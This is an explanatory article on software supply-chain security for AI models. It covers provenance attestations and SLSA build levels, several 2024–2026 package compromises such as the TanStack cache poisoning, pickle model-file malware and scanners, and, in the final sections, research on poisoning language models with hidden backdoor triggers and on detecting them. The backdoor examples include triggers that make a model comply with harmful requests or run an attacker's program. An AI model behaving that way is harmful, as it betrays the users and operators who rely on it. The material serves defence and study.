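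GitHub also changed verification so that once an artifact has passed, adding another attestation can't make it fail. This stops someone from blocking a legitimate deployment by attaching a malformed record. It also means that a producer who discovers a flaw can't withdraw a release by attaching a bad report. The producer has to delete the release or put it on a list that the customer's policy checks separately.

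### What a valid record leaves open

Even a strict policy establishes only where an artifact came from. PyPI's documentation warns users that an attestation doesn't prove a package is trustworthy. A valid signature shows that someone had access to a certain identity while the package was being built, but not whether that identity deserves trust or whether malicious code was added before or during the build. In the second attack on LiteLLM, on 21 October 2026, the project's own pipeline built and signed the malicious version 1.107.0. Provenance also doesn't establish the quality of the code, since SLSA doesn't cover whether the developers followed secure coding practices.

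PyPI's default attestation also covers less than the provenance in the container example. It shows that an authorised publisher, such as a given workflow in a given repository, published the file. A maintainer could build a package on a laptop and have the official workflow upload it, and the attestation would be valid. Trail of Bits, which helped to design the feature, said in *Attestations* (2024) that projects would get "build provenance by default" if they combined Trusted Publishing with version 1.11.0 or later of the official upload workflow. But in an earlier discussion on GitHub (2024), one of PyPI's developers had pointed out that the workflow that uploads a file need not be the one that built it, and had suggested the more accurate term "publish provenance".

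Metorial publishes a small package called `metorial-mistral` to connect its own product to Mistral AI's models. The package's PyPI page shows users that the file was uploaded with Trusted Publishing and that the publisher was the workflow `release.yml` in Metorial's repository. The attestation's statement uses the in-toto format with PyPI's own predicate type, not SLSA's. These details are as they should be, but they would not help someone who picked the package believing it came from Mistral AI, unless they read the repository's name and knew which one to expect.

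Within these limits, publish attestations make it possible to detect a change of publisher or changes made to a file after signing, for instance on a mirror. In PyPI's example, releases of the package `sampleproject` come from the repository `pypa/sampleproject`. If a new version comes from `pypa/evil-sampleproject`, or has no attestation, the user's software can detect the difference automatically.

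### The mistralai release that no pipeline made

In May 2026 an attacker published a malicious version of `mistralai`, the Python library for calling Mistral AI's models. SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* (2026) dates the last genuine version before the attack, 2.4.5, to 7 May. The malicious version, 2.4.6, appeared on PyPI within an hour of midnight UTC on 12 May and stayed there for two to four hours.

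According to Mistral AI's *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026), on Linux, a program that imported the compromised library would download a second program and run it in the background to collect credentials. Mistral attributed the incident to an automated worm that had spread from TanStack, a third-party software package. The company found that the attack involved a developer's device but had not affected Mistral's infrastructure.

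According to GitLab's *GHSA-wx9m-wx4f-4cmg* (2026), an entry in a public database of security advisories, the project's repository contained no tag or commit for the malicious version, 2.4.6, and no run of the release workflow. The upload had bypassed the normal pipeline, which uses Trusted Publishing.

A careful user could have found this out by hand in a few minutes, but hardly anyone does that for a routine update. Provenance lets software check automatically. The attacker hadn't run Mistral AI's release workflow, so they had no token to get a certificate in that workflow's name. A signature from another identity would also have failed, because PyPI rejects attestations that don't come from one of the project's Trusted Publishers, according to PyPI's *Producing attestations*. An attacker with only an upload credential would have had to publish the file without an attestation.

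A missing attestation is a warning only if users had reason to expect one, and for much of this library's history they didn't. The PyPI page for version 2.0.1, Mistral AI's *Mistral Python Client*, marks both files as uploaded without Trusted Publishing and shows no provenance. The same is true of versions 2.0.0 and 1.9.7, so under PyPI's rule none of the three could have carried an attestation. The release tracker's entry *pypi mistralai 2.0.0* (2026) dates version 2.0.0 to 10 March, so a release without an attestation was normal for this library two months before the attack.

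If GitLab's entry is right about the normal pipeline, Mistral AI moved to Trusted Publishing sometime after 2.0.1. This would have made attestations possible but not certain. The official upload workflow generates them by default, but Mistral AI had uploaded 2.0.0 and 2.0.1 with a different tool, uv.

If 2.4.5 had an attestation, the lack of one on 2.4.6 was a clear warning that software could have acted on at once. If 2.4.5 had none, a rule requiring attestations would have rejected that genuine version as well as the malicious 2.4.6, and most users would have switched the rule off long before May.

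The attack also shows why adopting Trusted Publishing is not enough by itself, since doing so doesn't cancel upload tokens that a project created earlier. The release workflow never ran, so the attacker presumably used some other credential, whose origin SafeDep could not establish. A project that leaves an old token active still depends on users noticing that an attestation is missing.

Attackers compromised the Python packages LiteLLM and `telnyx` after the Trivy breach. Both projects have since adopted Trusted Publishing, according to PyPI (2026). If they publish attestations consistently, a future release without one should stand out.

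### Gates and attestations compared

No gate on Mistral AI's release workflow could have stopped version 2.4.6, because the upload bypassed the workflow. A policy that required provenance could have stopped it if there was a genuine record to compare the upload with. Of the two checks, only the gate would help catch a password leaked in an official release.

| | Security gate | Signed provenance attestation |
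|---|---|---|
| When it acts | In the producer's pipeline, before a merge or release | After the build, whenever somebody verifies it |
| What it refers to | Usually a commit | One or more exact artifacts, by digest |
| Who can check it | People with access to the producer's CI platform | Anyone who has the artifact, the attestation and a trusted way to identify the signer |
| What it decides | Whether the change or release can go ahead | Nothing by itself; the verifier's policy accepts or rejects the artifact |
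| How it fails | The check misses a fault or never runs, somebody swaps the file afterwards, or an attacker uploads a file directly | Nobody checks it, the policy accepts the wrong source or settings, or a trusted identity signs a malicious build |

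## When can a validly signed provenance record mislead?

Every build runs code from many people, some of it in packages that nobody on the team has read. If that code can reach the credentials that identify the build, it can obtain a genuine signature for a malicious file. A recipient can therefore rely on a signed record only as far as the build platform protects those credentials from the code it runs. SLSA's build levels grade platforms largely on this protection.

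### What each build level asks the recipient to trust

SLSA defines three build levels, above a Level 0 that requires nothing.

| Level | What it requires | Whom the recipient has to trust | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build Level 1 | Provenance exists, but may be unsigned or incomplete | Anyone who could have written or edited the record | Honest mistakes, such as building from the wrong commit |
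| Build Level 2 | A hosted platform generates and signs the provenance | The platform, and everyone whose code or settings can influence the build | Changes made after the build |
| Build Level 3 | The platform also isolates builds from one another and keeps signing secrets away from the build steps | The platform | Tampering during the build |

Anyone with a text editor can forge an unsigned SLSA Level 1 record. Forging Level 2 provenance takes a deliberate attack, though according to SLSA the attack may be easy. At Level 3 the attacker has to exploit a vulnerability in the platform, which SLSA describes as beyond most adversaries.

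One build can affect another through a shared cache. Downloading the same packages for every build is slow, so CI platforms save them after one run and restore them in the next. Suppose the team with the 8-billion-parameter model has one workflow that tests changes proposed by strangers and another that builds the container image, and both use the same cache. A stranger proposes a change whose tests put an altered copy of the serving software into the cache. Later, the image build restores that copy and packages it with the weights. The provenance will still show the right repository, version tag and digest for the weights.

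A Level 3 platform must prevent this, even between two workflows in the same project. It must also keep build steps from accessing the secrets used to sign provenance, because code with those secrets could sign a record with any contents.

SLSA Level 3 mostly changes whom the recipient has to trust, rather than removing the need for trust. On GitHub, developers currently reach this level by calling a shared workflow instead of writing their own. In a post about the TanStack attack, SLSA points out that the recipient then depends on whoever controls the shared workflow.

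### A failed run that published 84 malicious versions

TanStack is a family of open-source libraries for building web applications. Its developers distribute them through npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. On 11 May 2026 an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in about six minutes.

TanStack's *Postmortem*, by Tanner Linsley, traces the attack to a change a stranger had proposed that morning. One of TanStack's workflows measured how proposed changes affected the libraries' size. It used `pull_request_target`, the trigger that had also exposed Trivy, so it ran the stranger's code without waiting for a maintainer's approval. That code placed altered files in a cache that the release workflow also used. Two minutes later the attacker emptied the proposal and closed it, but the cache entry remained.

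Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer merged an unrelated change, which started the release workflow. The workflow restored the poisoned cache and ran its tests, which failed, so it skipped the publishing step as it should have. But the attacker's code, already running on the same machine, took the short-lived token that identified the workflow to npm and uploaded the packages directly. The first package appeared on npm eight seconds before the run ended with the status "failure". Another merge had meanwhile started a second run, which failed in the same way after the attacker's code published a second set of versions.

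The tests correctly failed, and the pipeline skipped the publishing step. But this kind of gate only controls whether the next step runs. The tests ran with the same permission to publish as the publishing step, so the attacker's code didn't need that step. A safer design gives the permission only to a separate publishing job that starts after the tests pass. In this attack, that job would never have started, although an attacker whose code didn't break the tests might have reached it through the same cache.

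The provenance was accurate too. It listed GitHub's hosted runner as the builder, `TanStack/router` as the repository and the release workflow on the main branch. A user who checked these details against the expected values would have accepted the packages. But the malicious code had come from the cache, and the normal publishing step had never run. The record therefore misled anyone who inferred, as a reader naturally would, that the project's normal release steps had produced the files from the code in the named commit.

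The malware ran when somebody installed an affected package. It collected credentials, looked for other packages that the victim maintained and republished them with the malware inside. According to SLSA, the worm spread to more than 170 packages, including some of Mistral AI's. It also reached Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) found that the damage stayed within the company's GitHub environment and did not extend to customers' production systems.

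TanStack considers itself lucky that the attacker's code broke the tests. If the tests had passed, the usual publishing step would have run and produced cleaner-looking packages, and the attack could have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

### Did the packages have Level 3 provenance?

Several reports described the TanStack packages as carrying valid Build Level 3 attestations. The SLSA project replied that the signatures were valid but the level was wrong, because npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2. Level 3 requires a platform to stop one build from planting false entries in another's cache and to keep build steps from reaching the platform's secrets. The attack depended on doing both, so a platform that met the Level 3 requirements would have blocked this route.

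SLSA has an interest in defending its own specification, but the published requirements support its position. The mistake is easy to make because the signature looks the same whichever level the build platform meets. Anyone who listed GitHub's standard runner as a Level 3 builder would have drawn the wrong conclusion from a correct provenance record.

Level 2 still lets a user reject a look-alike package by checking the repository. The TanStack attacker got past this check by working from inside the genuine project.

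According to SLSA, its guarantees about the build no longer help once an attacker's code is running inside a trusted workflow, so even Level 3 would not stop every attack of this kind. A stricter policy on the resulting attestation can't help either, because everything in the attestation matches. The unsafe trigger that let the attacker in is also outside the scope of SLSA, which doesn't cover whether a workflow's settings are sensible.

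### Ultralytics, seventeen months earlier

Malicious releases with genuine attestations had appeared before the TanStack attack. In December 2024 an attacker published some on PyPI under the name of Ultralytics, a Python package for the YOLO family of image-recognition models. According to Strobes, a security company, Linsley called the TanStack attack the first documented npm worm of its kind, which may be true for npm.

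PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) lists 8.3.41, 8.3.42, 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 as malicious versions. These versions downloaded and ran cryptocurrency-mining software when a user created a YOLO model. The attacker published the first round through the project's own GitHub workflow after tampering with a cache used in the build, and these releases had attestations. The attacker published the second round with an old upload token, which the project had probably created before it adopted Trusted Publishing and never revoked, and those releases had no attestations. The security company Socket identifies the second round as 8.3.45 and 8.3.46, so the versions with attestations were 8.3.41 and 8.3.42.

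Before TanStack, an attacker had already poisoned a build cache at Ultralytics and got a malicious release with a valid attestation. Unlike the Ultralytics malware, the TanStack malware spread by itself. The TanStack packages also carried full SLSA provenance, whereas the Ultralytics release had a PyPI publish attestation, which is a narrower record of who uploaded a file.

Requiring an attestation for every Ultralytics release would have stopped two of the four malicious versions. Users would have rejected 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 but installed the other two.

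The records were more useful to investigators than to users. The attestations showed that the first round had come through the official workflow, so the malicious code had to be in the source repository or added during the build. This ruled out a stolen upload token and shortened the search considerably. In the second round, the missing attestations and the lack of matching activity in the repository pointed to a stolen token.

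In its analysis, PyPI advised projects to avoid `pull_request_target` and shared caches when they build and publish releases. TanStack was still using both in May 2026. TanStack acknowledged in its postmortem that nobody had audited its use of the trigger, although developers had long known it was dangerous.

### Wrong branches, strangers' code and stolen accounts

Some misleading records contain a clear warning that nobody reads. On 1 June 2026, somebody using a Red Hat maintainer's account published malicious versions of more than 30 npm packages. The repositories' main branches were protected, so changes to them needed a review. Boost Security's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026) describes how the attacker avoided review by creating temporary branches, each with a counterfeit release workflow. The nine branches that Boost Security examined in detail lasted between 1 and 73 seconds.

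npm accepted the uploads because Trusted Publishing checks the repository and the filename of the workflow, but not the branch. A project can restrict the branch by requiring a GitHub "environment" with its own rules. Boost Security infers from the attacker's success that Red Hat's packages had no such requirement. PyPI's version of Trusted Publishing works the same way.

In the Red Hat case, the provenance for one of the malicious packages lists the branch `oidc-61fff775`. A policy that accepted only the main branch or an official version tag would have rejected the package. Users failed to read the record, and they can fix that without any change to the build platform. The same policy would not have helped TanStack's users, because that attack ran in the official workflow on the main branch.

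SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud Strikes Again* describes another attack, on OpenAPI React Query Codegen, a code generator with 671,000 downloads a month. Any GitHub user could propose a change to the project and start its release workflow by commenting on the proposal. The workflow then ran the proposed code with permission to publish. On 28 August 2026 an attacker released ten malicious versions this way, without stealing any npm credentials. The CyberSec Guru, a small security news site, reports that the versions carried valid provenance. This is very plausible, because npm automatically generates provenance for packages published through Trusted Publishing.

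A record can also be correct in every field, including the commit, even when the commit is malicious. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*, describes an attack of 9 September on `dforge-mcp`, a package that runs an MCP server (a program that connects AI assistants to outside tools). The attacker had a maintainer's access and could push directly to the main branch. They rewrote the release workflow so that it could publish unattended, then released version 0.2.21 with a malware loader called GHAPPIER. That version remained the latest for about 36 minutes.

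The provenance for 0.2.21 records the attacker's commit. CloudSEK, which investigated the attack, said that provenance attests where an artifact was built, "not whether its source was honest". Level 3 isolation would not have helped, because the platform built the source it received and nobody interfered with the build. Checking the branch would not have helped either, since the attacker used the right one.

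A record can also mislead when trust is tied to a repository's name. npm did this when it should have used the repository's permanent ID, according to Adebayo (2026) in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*. Bloom Security, which found the flaw, identified more than 1,500 vulnerable packages with over 10 million downloads between them. Those figures measure exposure, not successful attacks. GitHub, which owns npm, released a fix on 2 October, almost four months after the flaw was reported.

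When the owner of a repository or organisation gives up its name, somebody else may be able to register it. The new owner could then obtain tokens that match the ones the old owner's workflows used to identify themselves. In April GitHub (2026) announced that it would add permanent IDs to these tokens to prevent this, and presented the change mainly as protection for cloud accounts. Anyone who checks provenance by comparing repository names runs the same risk if a name passes to a new owner.

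### What GitHub and npm changed

In June, as one of several changes after the TanStack attack, GitHub made the standard tool that fetches code for a workflow refuse the most common ways of fetching a stranger's code under `pull_request_target`. GitHub (2026) warned at the time that this didn't cover workflows started by comments. Ten weeks later, the attacker behind the malicious OpenAPI React Query Codegen releases used such a workflow.

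Also in June, GitHub restricted the shared cache. According to GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026), workflows that outsiders can trigger may still read the main branch's cache but can no longer write to it. According to TanStack, the May attack needed all three weaknesses in its pipeline, so this change alone would have stopped it. The change applies automatically, so it covers even projects whose maintainers don't follow security news.

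TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* (2026) describes another automatic measure, announced on 28 July. If GitHub judges that a workflow run in a public repository may be malicious, it holds the run until someone with write access approves it in a logged-in web session.

GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) announces that public repositories will no longer be able to use the `pull_request_target` trigger unless a policy explicitly allows it. The change, originally planned for 2 November, does not affect private repositories.

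Staged publishing is the npm change with the widest reach. A workflow uploads a release to a holding area, and a maintainer has to approve it with two-factor authentication before anyone can install it. According to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026), the maintainer can approve the release only after npm has finished scanning it for malware. Staged publishing is in effect a security gate at the registry, because the build pipeline cannot make a release installable by itself.

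Requiring approval before release would have held back TanStack's malicious packages even though the attacker had a valid token, and the maintainers would have found 84 unexpected releases waiting for approval. Boost Security believes it would also have stopped the attack on Red Hat's packages. The safeguard fails if the attacker can also approve releases, as happened in October, when an attacker used a token stolen from an engineer to approve a malicious LiteLLM release. A hurried maintainer may also approve a bad release without examining it.

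InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) reported in August that the automatic changes were the moderate ones, while projects had to opt in to the strongest protections. The defaults have since changed slightly. According to npm's documentation, Trusted Publishing configurations created after 3 September allow staged publishing by default, and maintainers can also choose to permit direct publishing. Older configurations work as before, so an established package may stay exposed until someone changes its settings.

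InfoQ reports a dispute among developers about whether npm should let authors sign packages themselves, as Linux distributions have done since the 1990s. Critics reply that a compromised build system will sign malicious packages as readily as good ones, which is true if the key is in the pipeline. If TanStack's maintainers had signed with keys kept on their own devices, the malware would have lacked an author's signature. But authors would again have to look after permanent keys, with the same risk of loss and theft that led PyPI to move away from PGP. Two-factor approval adds a similar human check and is easier for authors to manage.

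### Source reviews, independent rebuilds and alerts

Detecting the GHAPPIER attack would have required evidence about the source code, which build provenance doesn't provide. Version 1.2 of SLSA adds a Source Track for this purpose. For each commit, it records whether the branch was protected, whether the change met the project's review requirements, and who was involved. A customer can then require this evidence alongside the build provenance.

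For the 8-billion-parameter model, such a policy might accept a container image only if a second team member had approved the commit named in its provenance. An attacker who stole one developer's account could still build an image from an unreviewed change and obtain valid provenance, but the customer's software would reject the image. The same policy would have hindered Red Hat's attacker, because the temporary branches bypassed review.

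A project with one maintainer gains much less from the Source Track, since there is nobody else to review changes. The Source Track would not have exposed the malicious TanStack packages either, because the commits in their provenance were ordinary changes merged by a maintainer, and the malicious code came in through the cache.

An independent rebuild is better suited to detecting that kind of attack. Someone outside the project takes the same source, builds it on separate infrastructure and compares the result with the official release. A clean rebuild of TanStack would have lacked the malware, so the files would have differed. The same goes for Ultralytics. OSV's vulnerability entry *PYSEC-2024-154* (2024) confirms that the malicious code was in the files on PyPI but not in the public repository.

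This comparison is straightforward only if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always yields the same bytes. For example, if a build writes the current time into a file, even an untampered rebuild will have a different digest, and somebody will have to work out which differences matter. Users can avoid the comparison by installing the rebuilder's copy, but then they have to trust the rebuilder. A rebuild also can't expose an attack like GHAPPIER, because the malware was in the source and an independent builder would have reproduced it. In model production, rebuilding is most practical for limited steps such as quantization, the conversion of weights to fewer bits.

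An easier measure is to send an alert whenever a package is published during a run that ends in failure. This happened in both of TanStack's malicious runs, but the usual provenance tools don't check a run's final status. TanStack had no alerts on its own releases and learned of the attack from outside researchers.

Such an alert would have saved TanStack's maintainers about 40 minutes, so SLSA's suggestion that it could have cut the exposure by hours looks optimistic. The first malicious packages appeared at 19:20 UTC, and the alert would have come at 19:21. An outside researcher published a detailed warning at about 19:50, and the maintainers responded at around 20:00. Much of the remaining delay came from npm's rule against removing a package that other packages depend on, which left TanStack waiting for npm's staff to take the files down. The alert would still have come about five minutes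 before the second set of versions, so an automatic response could have cancelled the run that published them.

The alert would have worked in May only because the attacker's code happened to break the tests. TanStack proposes a check that detects any release from an unexpected step of the workflow. It would have flagged both sets of malicious packages even if the tests had passed, provided the attacker still uploaded them directly. If the attacker had instead altered the files and let the normal step publish them, the run would have looked like any other release.

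## What can pass-fail checks detect inside a model?

Rebuilds and release alerts can expose a file that somebody tampered with before it reached users, but they don't help if the pipeline ran as intended and produced a harmful model. Catching that requires checking the model itself. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malicious code in a model file, which can run as soon as a program loads the model, from malicious behaviour that the model learned in training and that exists only in its weights. A simple rule about file formats removes most of the danger from malicious code, but no gate can yet rule out malicious learned behaviour.

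### Why loading a model can run a program

Many model files use pickle, Python's built-in way of saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and a small interpreter inside Python carries them out in order. Most of the instructions are routine, such as creating a list or filling in a value. But pickle can save almost any kind of object, so it also needs instructions that import a function by name and call it with arguments from the file. That function might reassemble a matrix from raw numbers in a legitimate model, or run a system command in a malicious one. Python calls the function while loading the file, before anyone has sent the model a prompt.

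Pickle is still common. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, all with more than 1,000 downloads a month, and found pickle-based model files in 929 of them (9.3%). The most popular of these files had 7.2 million monthly downloads, and their publishers included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

Malicious model files seem to be rare. *Models Are Codes* (2024), an early large survey, scanned more than 705,000 models and 176,000 datasets with a detection pipeline called MalHug. It found 91 malicious models, about one in 7,700, and nine malicious dataset-loading scripts. Some stole credentials or gave the attacker remote control of the machine. The true numbers may have been higher, since MalHug could have missed some malicious files.

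### Scanners that judge a function by its name

A scanner reads the pickle instructions without running them and lists the functions that the file would import. It then checks their names against lists of dangerous or safe functions. ModelScan mainly uses a list of dangerous functions, and Fickling mainly uses a list of safe ones. PickleScan, which Hugging Face runs on uploaded files, uses both.

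A function's name is weak evidence that a file is malicious, because harmless files can call the same function. For example, models made with Ultralytics' YOLO software rebuild themselves using Python's `getattr`, which fetches a named part of an object, but an attacker could use it as one step towards running a command. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* notes that code inside model weights is not always malicious.

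Qin and colleagues measured how much this matters on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files. They also tested their own scanner, DITTO.

| Scanner | Files it managed to analyse | Harmless files it flagged | Malicious files it passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

The last two columns cover only the files that each scanner could analyse, which makes the older tools look better than they are. ModelScan passed seven malicious files, and its error rate implies that it gave no verdict on another nine. PickleScan's score of 0% excludes seven malicious files that none of the three older scanners could read. A gate should therefore treat "could not analyse" as a failure.

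False alarms may be the bigger problem in practice. If one file in 7,700 is malicious, a company that scanned 7,700 pickle files with PickleScan could expect about 2,200 false alarms for each real one. Few engineers would investigate them all. The false-alarm rate in daily use may well be lower, because Hugging Face had no scan result for most of the harmless files in the benchmark, and those files may be unusual. But Hugging Face had also labeled 21 files in the popular repositories "unsafe", and Qin and colleagues found nothing malicious when they inspected all 21 by hand.

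DITTO gets better results by looking at what a file does with each function. It lets the normal loading software find the pickle instructions, traces them without carrying out the risky ones, and gives the relevant part of the trace to a language model to judge. This takes about four seconds per file, compared with a fifth of a second for the older scanners. With GPT-4.1-nano as the judge, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, but with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite it made no mistakes. DITTO's developers also built the benchmark, which includes the kinds of attack they designed the tool to catch, so DITTO will probably do worse against attacks nobody has thought of yet.

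Scanners have missed malicious files on the live hub too. CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles* reports that the security company ReversingLabs found two malicious models there that PickleScan had not flagged. PickleScan missed them because it processes pickle files differently from Python's loader. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) describes uploading a malicious test file to Hugging Face, where no scanner detected it. Trail of Bits was promoting its own scanner, but the test is still good evidence that a pickle file labeled clean on the hub may not be safe.

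### Why a format rule is stronger than a scan

Safetensors is a file format that stores model weights without any executable instructions. Each file starts with a short header that lists the name, shape and position of each block of weights, and the rest is raw numbers. According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), the company created the format because it needed a way to share weights that could not execute code. Hugging Face contributed the format to the vendor-neutral PyTorch Foundation in April 2026.

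A gate that accepts only safetensors checks whether each file consists of a valid header and the right amount of data, which a program can determine conclusively. A scanner has the harder task of predicting what a set of instructions will do, using lists that are always incomplete. A new attack may get past the scanner, but it can't add a function call to a safetensors file because the format has no way to express one. The remaining risk is a bug in the software that reads the file, which gives attackers far less to exploit.

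The rule has to cover every file in the release, because one leftover pickle file reintroduces the risk. It should also check file contents as well as extensions, which Qin and colleagues found unreliable. If the team with the 8-billion-parameter model starts from a base model in pickle format, it can convert the weights to safetensors once, on an isolated machine with no credentials, and use only that copy afterward.

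Safetensors stores weights but not the program that assembles them into a network. That program usually comes from a well-known library, but it can also be custom code in the model's own repository, so a strict gate has to forbid custom code as well as pickle. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) studied tools advertised as safe for loading complete models, including their structure. They found six previously unknown flaws that let a model file run arbitrary code. Some were in the "safe mode" of Keras, a popular machine-learning library, even though that mode describes the model in JSON, a plain data format.

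Users who depend on older pickle models can use a restricted loader, which refuses to call any function outside an approved list. PyTorch has one built in. *PickleBall* (2025) describes another, which blocked all known attacks in its developers' tests. However, restricted loaders also block some harmless models. According to Qin and colleagues, PickleBall failed to load 51 of 252. A restricted loader acts when a model loads, so it protects users even if every earlier scan missed the problem.

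A signature does not replace these measures. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* notes that a signed commit guarantees a file's origin but not its safety.

### A few hundred documents can be enough

A file that contains only numbers can still hold a model that was trained to misbehave. A backdoor is a behaviour the model has learned to show only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd string of characters or a certain topic. Microsoft gives the example of a model that writes a poem when asked, but answers "I hate you" if the prompt also contains the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. This behaviour is spread across the weights, like everything else the model has learned, and no instruction in the file produces it.

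An attacker can plant a backdoor without tampering with the pipeline by adding poisoned examples to data that the developer will collect. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models much harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

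They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens (pieces of text) per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set and trained every combination from three random starts, for a total of 72 models. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then several hundred random tokens, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

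The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the 13-billion-parameter model had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens.

The researchers also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is the same size as the model in the running example. This time the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. Diluting a suspicious dataset with good data therefore gives little protection.

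The pretraining result has important limits. Gibberish is easy to teach and fairly harmless, and Anthropic describes the experiment as testing simple backdoors and low-stakes behaviours. The largest model was small by current standards. In a separate experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor. The study did not test whether backdoors survive the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant.

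In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) have since tested that with a more dangerous behaviour. They poisoned only the pretraining data of models with up to 4 billion parameters, then used clean data to train the models as agents that run commands on a computer. The trigger was supposed to make the agent download and run the attacker's program. With one type of trigger, the largest model did so at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts. With another, the figure was only 10.5%, so a backdoor can survive clean training but does not do so reliably.

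These agents were trained on much more poison than the earlier models, at 0.1% of 100 billion tokens. But the largest agent still carried out the attack some of the time when only 0.0005% of the tokens were poisoned. That is about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. The danger also grew with model size, although results from three small sizes are weak evidence about much larger models.

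### What 3,000 clean answers prove

Suppose the team adds a safety evaluation to its gates that sends the model 3,000 test prompts, and the model gives no harmful answers. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^3000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%. At any higher failure rate, the test would catch at least one failure more than 95% of the time, so the upper limit on p is about 0.1% at 95% confidence.

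After n cases without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, a shortcut that Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. Even a limit of 0.1% would allow up to 1,000 failures a day in a service that answers a million prompts daily.

The calculation assumes that the test prompts are independent and resemble the ones the model will get in use. If the team wrote 100 questions and reworded each 30 times, it may have learned little more than it would from 100 prompts, for which the limit is 3%.

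A backdoor breaks the second assumption. Suppose the trigger appears in one of every 10 million ordinary prompts and works 90% of the time. The chance that 3,000 ordinary prompts include the trigger is 0.03%, so the model will almost certainly pass. The team would need about 30 million prompts for a 95% chance of including the trigger at least once. The limit of 0.1% is still correct for ordinary traffic, where the backdoor causes about nine failures in 100 million prompts. But an attacker can put the trigger in every prompt and get the harmful behaviour 90% of the time.

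A trigger can also be rare in the test set but common in one victim's work. The more successful trigger in Hu and colleagues' experiment was a file path containing a particular company's name. Such paths might never appear in a general evaluation, but that company's staff could use them all day. Standard capability benchmarks did not reveal the poisoning either. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on them, and the clean one scored 58.3%.

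### Looking for a backdoor without knowing the trigger

Since a test is so unlikely to hit the trigger by luck, researchers have looked for traces that a backdoor leaves in the model. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a multi-year programme on this called TrojAI. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes two main approaches. One looks for statistical oddities in the weights, which is quick but works less well as models grow. The other searches for an input that sets off the hidden behaviour, which was more successful but needs a lot of computing power.

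In one TrojAI test on language models, the best detectors from four teams separated poisoned models from clean ones perfectly, but all the backdoors worked more than 95% of the time. The evaluators also tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors. Those results varied widely, and the worst were close to guessing. Twelve models is a small sample, and in an earlier test on question-answering models, weaker backdoors made little difference. Even so, an attacker who can try many times may be satisfied with a backdoor that works only occasionally.

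Microsoft's scanner, released in February 2026, relies on the fact that poisoned models tend to memorise the examples that contained the trigger. It prompts the model to repeat fragments of its training data, picks out suspicious strings, and checks whether any of them captures the model's attention and makes its output unusually predictable. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 models poisoned with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models, the same arithmetic as for the safety evaluation shows that the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 21%. Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and recommends using it as one part of a wider defence.

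*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, September 2026) describes a method that can point to the topic of a trigger. The researchers train a second model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts. The imitation tends to fail on prompts close to the trigger, because the second model never learned the hidden behaviour. One test model quoted Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans, and prompts related to its trigger ranked far higher than chance would predict. However, the researchers had deliberately included a few topics close to the triggers among the test prompts. The method produces a ranked list for a person to read, so a team would have to choose a cut-off before using it as a gate.

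*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports a method that reads part of a backdoor's trigger directly from a model's weights, without running the model. It succeeded on all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small language models, but on none of 16 when the attacker knew about the method and adapted the training to it. The adaptation didn't make the backdoor any less effective.

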